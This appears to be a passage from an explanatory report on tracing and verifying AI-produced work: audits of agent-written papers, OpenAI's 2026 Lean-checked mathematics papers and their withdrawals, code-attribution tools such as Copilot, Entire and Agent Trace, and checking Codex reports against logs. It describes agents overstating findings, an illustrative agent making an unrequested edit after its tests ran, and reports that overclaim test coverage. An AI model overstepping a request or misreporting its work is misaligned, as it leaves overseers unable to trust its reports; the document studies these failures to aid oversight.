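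The audit doesn't check conclusions, so a paper can have a perfect evidence chain for every number and still draw a false conclusion from them. For example, the ScientistOne paper states that all the systems matched or beat the human expert on all five tasks. But in its own table of scores, AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw and AI-Researcher did worse than the expert on Cloudcast, and AutoResearchClaw also did worse on LLM-SQL.

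Nguyen and Bagci found the same weakness when two people checked five agent-written papers by hand. Only one of 618 numbers was wrong, but most of the papers contained a claim that went beyond the study. One paper stated that mislabelled data reduces the accuracy of "linear classifiers", a broad family of methods, but the study had tested only one. The system's claim auditor had approved similar wording because it could link the sentence to a supported claim about that one method. Nguyen and Bagci write that such an auditor has the same blind spots as the claims it relies on.

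Their remedy is to list what a study did not test. For this paper, the list would include "linear classifiers", with a note that the study covered only logistic regression. A program rejects any sentence that states a finding using the broader term, unless the sentence also names what was tested. With such lists, the auditor caught four of the five overstated sentences that people had found, up from three. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing those five sentences, so the improvement still needs testing on other papers.

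## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics papers: checkable proofs, withdrawals and credit

People usually have to judge the conclusions of a scientific paper, but a program can check a mathematical proof step by step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent of them came with proof code that such a program can check. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no such code. Later that month, it announced a proof about quantum fields. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but found that it didn't properly credit earlier work.

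### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 problems, many of which have more than one paper. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) repeats OpenAI's count that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

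OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the records that accompany the papers. Their coverage varies a good deal:

| Record | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Proof code in the language Lean | About 45 per cent of the manuscripts |
| Prompts | Ten results |
| Summaries of the model's reasoning | The same ten results |
| Computing used | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
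| Problems attempted | A total of about 4,000 |

The number of attempts matters less here than for Kosmos, because a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed. But for papers without checked proofs, a person or program had to pick the successes out of 4,000 attempts. If that selection wrongly passed 1 per cent of the failures, about 37 of the 372 results would be false.

### What a Lean proof ties together

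Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Its creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that definitions and proofs are written in the same language and that a small core program, the kernel, checks them. Other programs can check an exported proof independently, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

A Lean theorem includes a formal statement and its proof, along with the definitions and earlier theorems that both rely on. Many of these come from Mathlib, a shared library that experts have checked. A project normally records the exact Git commit of each library it uses, so a later reader can check the proof again with the same definitions. With an ordinary citation, a person has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper, so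 that link is still only declared.

Suppose a paper states that for every number *n* there is a prime greater than *n*, and an agent supplies this code:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem primes_never_run_out (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The symbol `∃` means "there is", and the arrow means "if … then". The formal statement means that for every *n* there is some *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* is prime. The last line proves this by choosing *p* = 0. Zero is never greater than *n*, so the statement is trivially true. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the code doesn't support the paper's claim. A faithful version would replace the arrow with `∧` ("and"), and the same proof would then fail because 0 isn't prime.

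A proof that compiles in Lean rules out a statement that is accidentally false, but not one that is accidentally too weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a false statement, a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody will ever get a proof of it to compile.

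This matters most when the statement is long. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that fix its meaning take up about 5,600 lines and include the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general family. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. The proof would be weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list.

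### How many of the papers have this support?

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share of papers with a "complete Lean certificate" at 42 per cent, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The word "complete" was too generous, because in November Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If each theorem corresponds to one paper, Lean code states the main result of about 252 papers, or 35 per cent of the release.

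Paper 194, one of the 38, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in all dimensions. The main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI presented the code as accompanying the paper and never claimed that it covered more. But a reader who sees that a paper "has Lean code" can easily assume that the whole paper has been checked.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, puts a Lean badge on any family of papers that has a formalisation in OpenAI's repository. The badge helps people find the code, but it doesn't show which theorems have been formalised, since a family can contain several papers and each paper several theorems. A better record would pair each numbered theorem in a paper with the Lean theorem that states it, and name the person who compared the two.

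Someone also has to compile the code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling a model's code also requires an isolated environment, because it could in theory delete the user's files.

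An auditor should also look for shortcuts. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof and lets a programmer add an unproved assumption as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` reveals both. The kernel can also have bugs, and Xena links to an August 2026 post-mortem of a bug that affected the kernel's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. A second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

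The author expects OpenAI's proofs to pass these tests, and the only problem is that people haven't run them all yet. In most of the formalised papers, any weakness is likely to be a mismatch between the code and the prose, which a mathematician who knows Lean can usually check for fairly quickly.

### The three withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. Retraction Watch's summary of OpenAI's explanation does not include who found the error or how.

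None of the three had Lean code, and OpenAI had warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Lean would very probably have caught a wrong sign, because it checks that each step follows exactly from the ones before.

Papers without Lean code may, however, cluster in the fields where formalisation is hardest. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a topic closely tied to the Hodge conjecture in algebraic geometry. Stating that conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the definitions. If so, readers can't use the reliability of the formalised papers to judge papers in those fields.

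The repository's public history file records the withdrawals, and Retraction Watch could still link to the page of a withdrawn manuscript. This is better than silent deletion because anyone who had already cited the paper can find out what happened to it. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17, or about 2 per cent of the manuscripts if each repaired proof was in a different one. The true error rate is probably higher, since mathematicians had had only four days to read the manuscripts.

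The two dependent papers were easy to find because they belonged to the same release. If an outside mathematician had already built on the faulty construction, OpenAI would have had no list that included that work, and the published explanation doesn't address work outside the release. Within a single Lean project, removing a theorem stops every proof that relied on it from compiling, so dependent proofs are found automatically. Ordinary papers need separate tools to track these dependencies.

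### Did OpenAI prove the theorem it announced?

In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists have long used it without a proof that it makes mathematical sense. Proving that it exists is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half concerns the "mass gap", the least energy a particle in the theory can have.

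OpenAI asked outsiders to assess the result. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company assigned a team of "shepherds" to each of three discoveries it announced together. Each team was to understand and verify the proof, write an explanation for people, check which earlier work it cited, and decide how to publish the material. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* names the physicist David Gross as chair of the five-member Yang–Mills team, which also includes Arthur Jaffe. Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the prize problem, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether the theorem was the right one.

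On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

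The statement doesn't specify the missing conditions, but the prime-number example shows the general danger. An existence theorem states that some object meets a list of conditions, and if the list is too short, the wrong object may meet them all. Rechecking the original proof would not have exposed the omission, because the proof was valid.

The work took five specialists about a month. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with standard ones in physics and mathematics and with OpenAI's informal account. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. Most of the 722 manuscripts will never get this much attention, although few of them need so many new definitions.

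The committee drew criticism for keeping the material private while checking it. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, so that a proof can appear with an account of what the proof does and doesn't establish. But it decided that the physics community should set any such policy, and on 25 November it released everything else it held. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about. The "unassessed" label is a small but useful piece of provenance, because readers might otherwise assume that the committee's approval of one proof extended to the rest.

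### Where the ideas came from

Douglas and colleagues also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but they didn't name that work in their statement of 25 November. The lack of proper credit doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but a valid proof doesn't show who first had its ideas.

Formalisation can even make it harder to see which earlier work a proof drew on. A human author who needs a known theorem usually cites the paper that proved it. Lean requires the whole proof, so if the theorem isn't in a library, the model has to write out a proof of it. The finished code then doesn't depend on the earlier paper and may not cite it. The code does record which library theorems it uses, but these are logical dependencies, so it may use a routine fact about addition a thousand times without mentioning the paper that suggested the whole strategy.

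In the summer, experts had already accused OpenAI of misconduct over earlier results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper that week. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argued that a company doing high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. Mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration in June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, the declaration warns that AI companies use published research without consent and threaten the integrity of attribution.

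OpenAI's name on a result identifies who should answer for an error, but a separate record is needed to show where the argument came from. The prompts would show which papers and hints people gave the model, and the session log would show what it looked up. For the October release, outsiders have the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed. Such a summary is more like a work report than a log, and it can leave out a borrowed idea as easily as a paper can.

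Even a complete log would not record that a model used an idea it had learned from a paper during training. An expert can find an earlier paper with the same idea, but that doesn't prove the model got the idea from that paper.

An earlier paper can deserve credit even if nobody can prove that it influenced the model. A mathematician who independently rediscovers a method is still expected to cite the earlier paper after learning of it. A company can therefore give proper credit without knowing how its model arrived at a proof, as long as someone searches the literature before publication. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases. For each main idea in a proof, the most useful entry would give the earliest known source and the name of whoever searched for it, and would note separately whether the model read that source during the run.

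## Copilot, Entire and Agent Trace: linking code to the request behind it

For each line of a file, `git blame` shows the commit that last changed it, with the commit's author and date. If an agent wrote the line, the named author may never have read it, and the request that led to it isn't in Git. Several systems now link a line or a commit to the agent session that contains the request.

### What git blame shows

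Suppose the date repair went into use in June. In December, a customer notices that exports omit orders from the last day of the chosen period. A colleague finds the faulty comparison on line 47 of `export.py` and looks up its history:

```
$ git blame -n -L 47,47 export.py
7c1e4a90 41 (Nell Price 2026-06-09 10:44:12 +0100 47)  if start <= order.date < end:
```

The last `<` should be `<=`. The output begins with the commit's hash and the line's number in that commit. The line was number 41 then, and someone has since added six lines above it. Nell Price, a programmer, asked for the date repair. An agent on her laptop wrote the line, but the commit was made under her name.

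*AgenTag* (2026) notes that some agents open pull requests from labelled accounts, but developers also often run the same agents locally and submit the work from personal accounts. *AgenTag* tries to identify the agent from its typical behaviour, and the code itself added almost nothing to the method's accuracy. Correctly identifying the agent would still not show what the developer asked it to do.

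The TODO Group, an association for companies' open-source offices, lists questions an auditor might ask months after a merge: which model and instructions produced the code, what checks ran, and who approved the result. Git records who committed the change, and automated testing records whether a fixed set of checks passed, but neither shows why the June commit changed the date range.

### Copilot's commits and session logs

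GitHub Copilot's cloud agent works on GitHub's servers, in a temporary environment where it can edit files and run tests. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that Copilot is the author of the resulting commits and that the person who started the task is the co-author. Since March 2026, each commit message has also included a trailer with the address of the session log. If Nell had given the date repair to this agent, the message might read:

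```
Fix date order in customer exports

Co-authored-by: Nell Price <nell@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
```

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* presents the trailer as a permanent link for code review and later audits. The log shows the agent's written reasoning and the tools it used. Nell can send more instructions while the agent works, so the full request may be spread over several messages.

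Git lets anyone enter any author name, so a person could once pass off a commit as Copilot's. Copilot's cloud agent began signing its commits in April 2026. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) describes the signature as confirmation that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. A Git signature covers the commit message, including the trailer with the log's address, but not the log itself. The signed trailer is therefore stronger evidence than one that a person typed.

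GitHub's February 2026 announcement, *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, says the log also highlights generated code that matches a public GitHub repository, with a link to the original and any licence that may apply. GitHub compares the code and its surroundings, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on its site. It refreshes the index only every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that the code is original.

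A match is also weak evidence of copying. In a sample entry from an editor's log, GitHub lists two matches for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that many people have solved in nearly the same way. One match is licensed under GPL-3.0, which requires anyone who distributes a program based on the code to offer the source on the same terms. The other is labelled NOASSERTION, which means that GitHub found no licence and doesn't give permission to copy. Each match's address contains a commit hash, so it points to the version that matched even if the file has changed since.

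Organisations can set Copilot to block matching code in some products, but the cloud agent doesn't support blocking. It keeps the code and highlights the match in the log, so the safeguard works only if someone reads the log before the merge.

### Entire's checkpoints

Entire records sessions with agents that run on a programmer's own machine, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It also supports Copilot's command-line version, but not Copilot on GitHub's website.

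The tool relies on hooks, which are small programs that other software runs automatically at set moments. Entire uses agent hooks to collect the prompts, transcript, tool activity and changed files during the session. When someone commits, Git hooks link this material to the commit by adding a trailer:

```
Fix date order in customer exports

Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7
```

The ID leads to a checkpoint, a stored record of the work behind the commit. According to Entire, the checkpoint includes the prompts, the transcript, the tool calls and whether the agent or a person wrote the changed lines.

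One session can lead to several commits, and one commit can contain work from several sessions. Suppose that in one session Nell asks the agent to fix the date order, extend the invoice code and reword a help page, and she commits after each task. The three commits have different checkpoint IDs, all leading to the same session. If the agent instead writes a function in one session and its test in another, and Nell commits both together, that commit has one checkpoint containing two sessions. An auditor therefore can't assume that everything in a transcript concerns the commit, or that a commit came from only one request.

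Entire keeps checkpoints in the project's repository, away from the branches programmers work on. It used to store them on a branch called `entire/checkpoints/v1`. Entire reports that repositories set up with version 0.10.0 or later use a different kind of Git reference by default, so an auditor should check the project's settings before concluding the records are missing. A team can also send checkpoints to a separate repository, which is useful when the code is public but the conversations should stay private.

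A commit without the trailer may still contain an agent's code. Entire makes no checkpoint if nobody installed the hooks for that agent. It may also ask at commit time whether to link the session, and the programmer can decline. The programmer can also delete the trailer. If a hook fails, someone can attach the session later.

### Agent Trace, field by field

Each of these products has its own format, which makes it hard to write one program that reads them all. In January 2026, the maker of the Cursor code editor proposed a shared format in Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026). A record for the date repair might look like this:

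```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "3f2b8c1e-5d47-4a9b-8e60-1c7d2f9a4b35",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-09T09:44:12Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "7c1e4a90b3d2f6587e1a0c9b4d3f2e6a5b8c7d10"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "export.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(address of the conversation)",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101"
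      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 38,
        "end_line": 44,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5ad01c7e"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `revision` | The version of the project that the line numbers refer to; in Git, a commit hash |
| `path` | The file, relative to the top of the repository |
| `ranges` | The first and last line of each stretch of code from this conversation, counting from 1 |
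| `contributor` | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, with the model's name if there is one |
| `url` | Where to look up the conversation |
| `content_hash` | A hash of the lines in the range, for finding them again if they move |

A tool can use the content hash to find lines that have moved within a file or to another file, if their text is unchanged. The hash in the example uses MurmurHash, which is fast but doesn't protect against deliberate forgery.

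The Agent Trace specification deliberately leaves out legal ownership, the model's training data and any judgement of the code's quality. It also doesn't specify where to store the records. It has no fields for the requester's name, the request itself or test runs, so an auditor has to find these through the linked conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by one of the companies backing the format, argues that conversations are too long to put in every record and that linking to them helps keep personal and sensitive information out.

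A valid record can consist of only a version number, an ID, a time, a file and a range of lines, with no commit or conversation address. Such a record is enough to count AI-written lines, but an auditor can't use it to find the commit or conversation they came from. The specification also contains a small mistake that suggests limited testing. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as "1.0", so a strict checker would reject the specification's own sample records, which use "0.1.0".

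To find a line's origin, Cursor recommends using blame to find the commit that last touched line N, looking up the record for that commit and file, and finding the range that contains line N. The last step fails for the faulty comparison if N is still the line's current number, 47, because the range covers lines 38 to 44. The program has to use the line's number in that commit, 41, which `git blame` prints only with the `-n` option.

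### Git AI's move to single tool calls

A session can last for hours and cover unrelated tasks, so an auditor given only a link to the whole session may have to search hundreds of steps. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, had this problem until it changed its records in May 2026.

After an agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI records which lines changed. At the commit, it gathers these records into a Git note, which is text that Git attaches to a commit without altering the commit. In the original format, a note for the date repair would have assigned lines 38 to 44 of `export.py` to `session_1` and listed the session's agent, model, human author and address below.

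Git AI's *Sessions v2 and Cursor background agents* says the tool now links each line to the exact tool call that produced it, and calls the old links "too low-res to be useful". When one agent starts several helpers, Git AI now records the session's branches instead of flattening them into a single list, so an auditor can see which helper made an edit.

The new link for the faulty comparison would lead to the edit in which the agent tidied the file after running the tests, whereas the old link would have led to the start of a session that was supposedly about date order.

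Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, argue that a single step can provide too little context. The prompt just before an edit is often something like "go with the first option", which is unclear without the discussion before it. Their tool, an add-on for the Visual Studio Code editor, links each line to a "Tasklet", which contains the prompt that changed the code, the planning prompts that led to it, and the agent's replies. For Claude Code and Codex, it includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. This limit is a guess at where a discussion began, so the record of a long discussion would omit the opening, where the programmer usually states the aim. Albu and colleagues' comparison of tools, dated October 2026, still lists Git AI as linking lines to sessions.

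### Tracing the December fault

Nell's team used Entire in June, so her colleague can follow the fault back from line 47.

1. **Line to commit.** `git blame` gives commit `7c1e4a90`.
2. **Commit to session.** The trailer leads to checkpoint `a3b2c4d5e6f7`, which contains the session's transcript. Entire also has an experimental command, `entire why export.py:47`, that goes directly from the line to the prompt and session.
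3. **Session to request.** Nell had asked for dates with the day before the month. She had said nothing about which orders to include, so the change to the comparison went beyond her request.
4. **Session to tests.** The transcript shows one test run, which passed, followed by the edit that tidied the file. The result was already stale when Nell committed.
5. **Test result to file version.** No recorded link exists. The colleague works out the order from the transcript, checks out the June commit and runs the tests again. They pass, because none of them covers the last day of a period. Rerunning the tests in June wouldn't have caught the fault either.
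6. **Session to other changes.** Two more checkpoints share the session. The one for the help page is harmless, but the invoice code contains the same faulty comparison.
7. **Change to later copies.** In August, another programmer copied the comparison into `refunds.py` by hand. Nothing connects that file to the session, and the colleague finds it only by searching the project for similar code.

The colleague can now correct three files and add a test for the last day. The other systems would have supplied some of the same steps:

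| Step | Copilot cloud agent | Entire | Git AI | Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line to commit | `git blame` | `git blame` | `git blame` | `git blame` |
| Commit to session | Log address in the message | Checkpoint ID in the message | Git note | Conversation address, if included |
| Line to the step that wrote it | Search the log | Prompt, through an experimental command | Tool call | Optional link to a prompt |
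| Session to request and tests | Session log | Transcript | Stored session, if accessible | Only through the conversation |
| Test result to file version | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Session to other commits | Search for the log address | Search the checkpoints | Search the notes | Search the records |
| Change to copies made by hand | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The useful level of detail depends on the direction of the search. A link to one tool call saves the most reading when searching backwards from code to the request behind it. That link would have been too narrow for the forward search, because the faulty comparison in the invoice code was written by a different tool call, which is linked to the first through their shared session.

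Linking a test result to a file version requires a separate record, such as the one that Assay and K-Dense BYOK use to mark evidence as stale. Entire takes temporary snapshots of the code during a session, which might have shown exactly what the June tests ran on, but it deletes them after a successful push once the session has ended cleanly.

### Squashed and rebased commits

Programmers often tidy a branch before merging it. A squash combines several commits into one, and a rebase replays commits on top of a newer version of the project. Both create new commits with new hashes, so a record that identifies a commit by its old hash points to a commit outside the project's main history.

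Entire puts the checkpoint ID in the commit message instead of relying on the hash because, as Scarlett (2026) explains in *The Entire CLI*, the message can survive a rebase, a squash or an amended commit. Copilot's log address can also survive these changes, although a rewritten commit loses Copilot's signature.

The weakness is that the links survive a squash only if the person writing the new commit message keeps them. If Nell replaces three messages with "Fix exports", all three links disappear. If she pastes the messages together, the links remain, but Git recognises trailers only at the end of a message, so a program that uses Git's own trailer reader would find the last group and miss the others.

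Git AI has the opposite problem. Its notes don't change the commit message, but Git files each note under a commit's hash, so the tool has to copy or merge notes whenever the hash changes. This usually takes 5 to 100 milliseconds. After a rebase, Git AI goes through the new commits in order and matches their contents to the earlier attributions, even if someone has reordered or split the code.

Keeping attributions accurate when Git history changes is hard. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that several teams lost or misassigned attributions through squashed merges, rebased branches and pull requests from copies of a repository. The developers later rewrote the code that handles these changes and now test it with random sequences of them. The documentation still lists gaps, including files renamed with `git mv`.

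Agent Trace leaves each implementation to decide how to preserve attribution when commits are rewritten. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, a draft Morrison submitted to an internet standards body, proposes signing the hash of the project's files instead of the commit's hash, so that attribution survives rewriting. This works for a squash that leaves the files unchanged. But a rebase onto a newer version usually brings in other people's changes, which alter the hash, so the signature would no longer match.

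For most teams, an ID in the commit message seems the safer choice, because ordinary Git commands usually preserve it and people can see it. An automatic check before each merge could reject a squashed commit if its message is missing an ID from the original commits.

### Deleted and restricted logs

Code with Agent Traces stays linked to the conversation behind it only while the company hosting the conversation keeps it and lets the auditor read it. Cognition's promise in its post that the code will never lose this link therefore depends on that company.

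Retention varies even within Copilot. jorgebalderas (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* that GitHub keeps the coding agent's session logs for the life of the account, but keeps other Copilot prompts for 28 days or not at all, depending on how the customer uses the service. Users can delete Copilot sessions from an editor or the command line, but can only archive the cloud agent's sessions.

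Access to sessions also varies. Anyone with access to a repository can normally read its cloud agent sessions, while local sessions stay private unless their owner shares them. On Git AI's hosted platform, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it. This protects staff from having every clumsy prompt examined, which worried several people in Albu and colleagues' survey. But if Nell has left the company by December, her colleague may find a working link to a transcript that only Nell can open.

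Since July 2026, some of GitHub's enterprise customers have been able to keep their own copies of Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls by sending them to a store they control (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). They have to set this up in advance, because the alternative, a download on request, covers only the last 48 hours.

Another option is to keep a short signed record with the code. TODO Group describes OpenFab, an experimental project that writes acceptance criteria from a request, produces the code, runs the checks and signs a statement of how the work was done. It can also require several people to approve a change. Anyone can verify the statement offline, even after the code moves to another host. Such a statement would have shown that Nell's tests ran, but finding the unrequested edit would still have required the transcript.

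### Secrets in transcripts

Agents read configuration files and print error messages, so a transcript can easily contain a password. Storing the transcript in Git makes the leak worse, because everyone who copies the repository may receive the password, and deleting it from one copy does not remove it from the others.

Entire's *Privacy and Redaction* lists what the tool removes by default before storing a checkpoint: access keys and tokens, database connection strings, private keys, and web addresses that contain login details. The tool looks for known patterns and for strings that appear random, so it may miss a short, ordinary password. It doesn't scan images, so it would store a screenshot of a customer's account intact. It removes other personal data, such as email addresses, only if that option is turned on.

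Another filter uses a language model to find names, addresses and account numbers, but it works only with the older branch-based storage. A team that turns it on in a newly enabled repository could therefore publish transcripts the filter never checked. Entire warns about this and advises customers to treat redaction as a safety net rather than a guarantee.

Visual Studio Code's *Query session history with chronicle* describes a similar filter for Copilot sessions, which removes passwords and keys before the data goes to the cloud. Git AI keeps sessions out of Git and stores only links to them in its notes. This limits how far a leaked password can spread, but it makes the record depend on a second store.

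The separate private repository that Entire offers looks like the best compromise for a public project. Outsiders would see the checkpoint ID in the commit, and the team could give an auditor access to the transcript without publishing it.

### Lines that people edit by hand

The June commit had a clear author because Nell accepted the agent's code unchanged. People often edit an agent's line before committing it, and then neither "human" nor "AI" describes the line well.

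Git AI compares the files before and after each tool call, and counts changes made between agent runs as human. Agent Trace has a "mixed" label, but doesn't define how much editing is needed for it to apply. Tracybot keeps the agent as the author if the old and new versions of a changed block are similar enough. It measures similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that researchers devised for machine translation, and its default threshold is 0.75.

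The standard form of BLEU compares runs of one to four words. If a person changes one word in the middle of a ten-word block, 9 of 10 single words still match, along with 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four. The score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions:

(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

That is below the threshold, so the block is now attributed to a human. The same edit in a forty-word block scores about 0.93, and that block stays attributed to the agent. But changing `<=` to `<` is equally serious in both blocks. A similarity score can measure how much of the text a person rewrote, but an auditor tracing a fault needs to know who changed that one symbol.

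Albu and colleagues tested Tracybot's attributions by showing screenshots of five cases to 24 people, 19 of whom had at most two years' professional experience. In four cases, more than 83 per cent agreed with the tool. Participants found labelling code as either human or agent too simple, and asked for layers that show both. Tracybot already keeps each line's earlier Tasklets, which are probably more useful to an auditor than any single label.

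The label "human" can also mean that the software didn't record the edit. Tracybot credits a person with every line it didn't trace, including code pasted from a chatbot. According to its changelog, Git AI silently failed to track edits by several agents after their editing tools were renamed. Agent Trace's label "unknown" is more accurate for code that the recorder can't track.

### A transcript or a short reason?

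A complete transcript can answer questions that nobody thought of at the time, but few people want to read one during a code review. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes recording the reasons for a change as trailers in the commit message. For the date repair, they might be:

```
Show the day before the month in British exports

Constraint: Other countries' exports must not change
Rejected: Let customers choose the format | needs a new settings page
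Tested: Date order (unit test)
Not-tested: Exports that cover several time zones
```

These lines take seconds to read, need no extra storage and remain available if the session log is lost. They would also stop a later agent from proposing the settings page again. Stetsenko argues that agents can write the trailers because they already have the context. He concedes that people may approve poor ones without reading them.

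Such a summary also can't list gaps that its author hasn't noticed. In the example, the agent hadn't detected that its tidying changed which orders the export included, so it didn't mention the last day of the period. The transcript contains the edit whether or not anyone thought it mattered.

Albu and colleagues object that summaries leave out rejected options and the reasons for a choice. Lore has a place for both, so the objection applies more to automatic session summaries than to Lore. Tracybot can also turn a Tasklet into a formal decision record. It fills in the prompts and options, and the developer writes the reasons and consequences.

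Developers disagree about the value of the history. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of a programming tool called EvoGraph, participants disagreed on whether seeing the AI conversation would change how they reviewed code. They agreed more that, in their own work, they wanted help telling generated code from code they had written.

No experiment has settled the question. Stetsenko suggests comparing two teams over six months, one using Lore, and Albu and colleagues leave a comparison of full conversations with summaries to future work. On present evidence, a short reason with a link to the transcript seems the best default. Reviewers and later agents would read the reason, and an auditor would open the transcript when something had gone wrong. The edits and test results in the transcript are firmer evidence than the agent's own explanations.

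### Adoption in late 2026

Copilot's links require the least effort, because its cloud agent adds them to every commit it makes and is available on all of Copilot's main paid plans. They don't cover the many commits that developers make with local agents.

Agent Trace's initial supporters included Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI and Google's coding agent Jules. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported early support in the agents Cline and OpenCode, and advised teams to assess tools that use the format. By November, the specification was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0, and its questions about storage and rebasing remained open.

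Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* announced that the project, which had about 2,900 GitHub stars at the time, was now part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) dates the news to September and reports that OpenAI hired the founders to help show the value of its coding agent, Codex. Showing that value requires reliable counts of the lines of code that survive, but an audit also requires the request behind the code and the tests.

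Stars and lists of supporters don't show how many commits have a working link to a session. Large public collections suggest that most older agent code has no such link. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents in 116,211 repositories up to August 2025. The dataset includes no session transcripts. Since then, enough developers have published Entire checkpoints for researchers to compare agents' reports of their work with what happened in the sessions.

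## Codex and SWE-chat: checking work reports against session logs

Developers rarely follow everything an agent does, so they often rely on the work report alone to decide whether to accept a change. The session log can show whether the report is accurate. OpenAI linked reports to logs in the first version of Codex, its coding agent, and researchers have since used published logs to measure how often work reports are wrong.

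### Codex's citations to the terminal

Codex launched in May 2025 as an agent that runs each task in its own container on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), Codex's reports cite terminal logs and test outputs so that users can trace the steps of a task. In a safety document published the same day, OpenAI (2025) says it trained the model to provide this evidence.

OpenAI also published the model's standing instructions, which define two kinds of citation. A file citation gives a path and line numbers, and a terminal citation gives the ID of a piece of terminal output and the line numbers within it. Codex was to cite files when summarising its code changes and the terminal when describing its tests.

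In simplified notation, a report on the date repair might cite this output:

```
Report:   All tests pass. (terminal output 7, lines 1-3)

Output 7
line 1    $ pytest tests/test_export.py
line 2    tests/test_export.py ......
line 3    6 passed in 0.41s
```

A reader can confirm in seconds that the agent ran tests and six passed. The command also shows that the agent ran only one test file, so the claim should have been "All six export tests pass."

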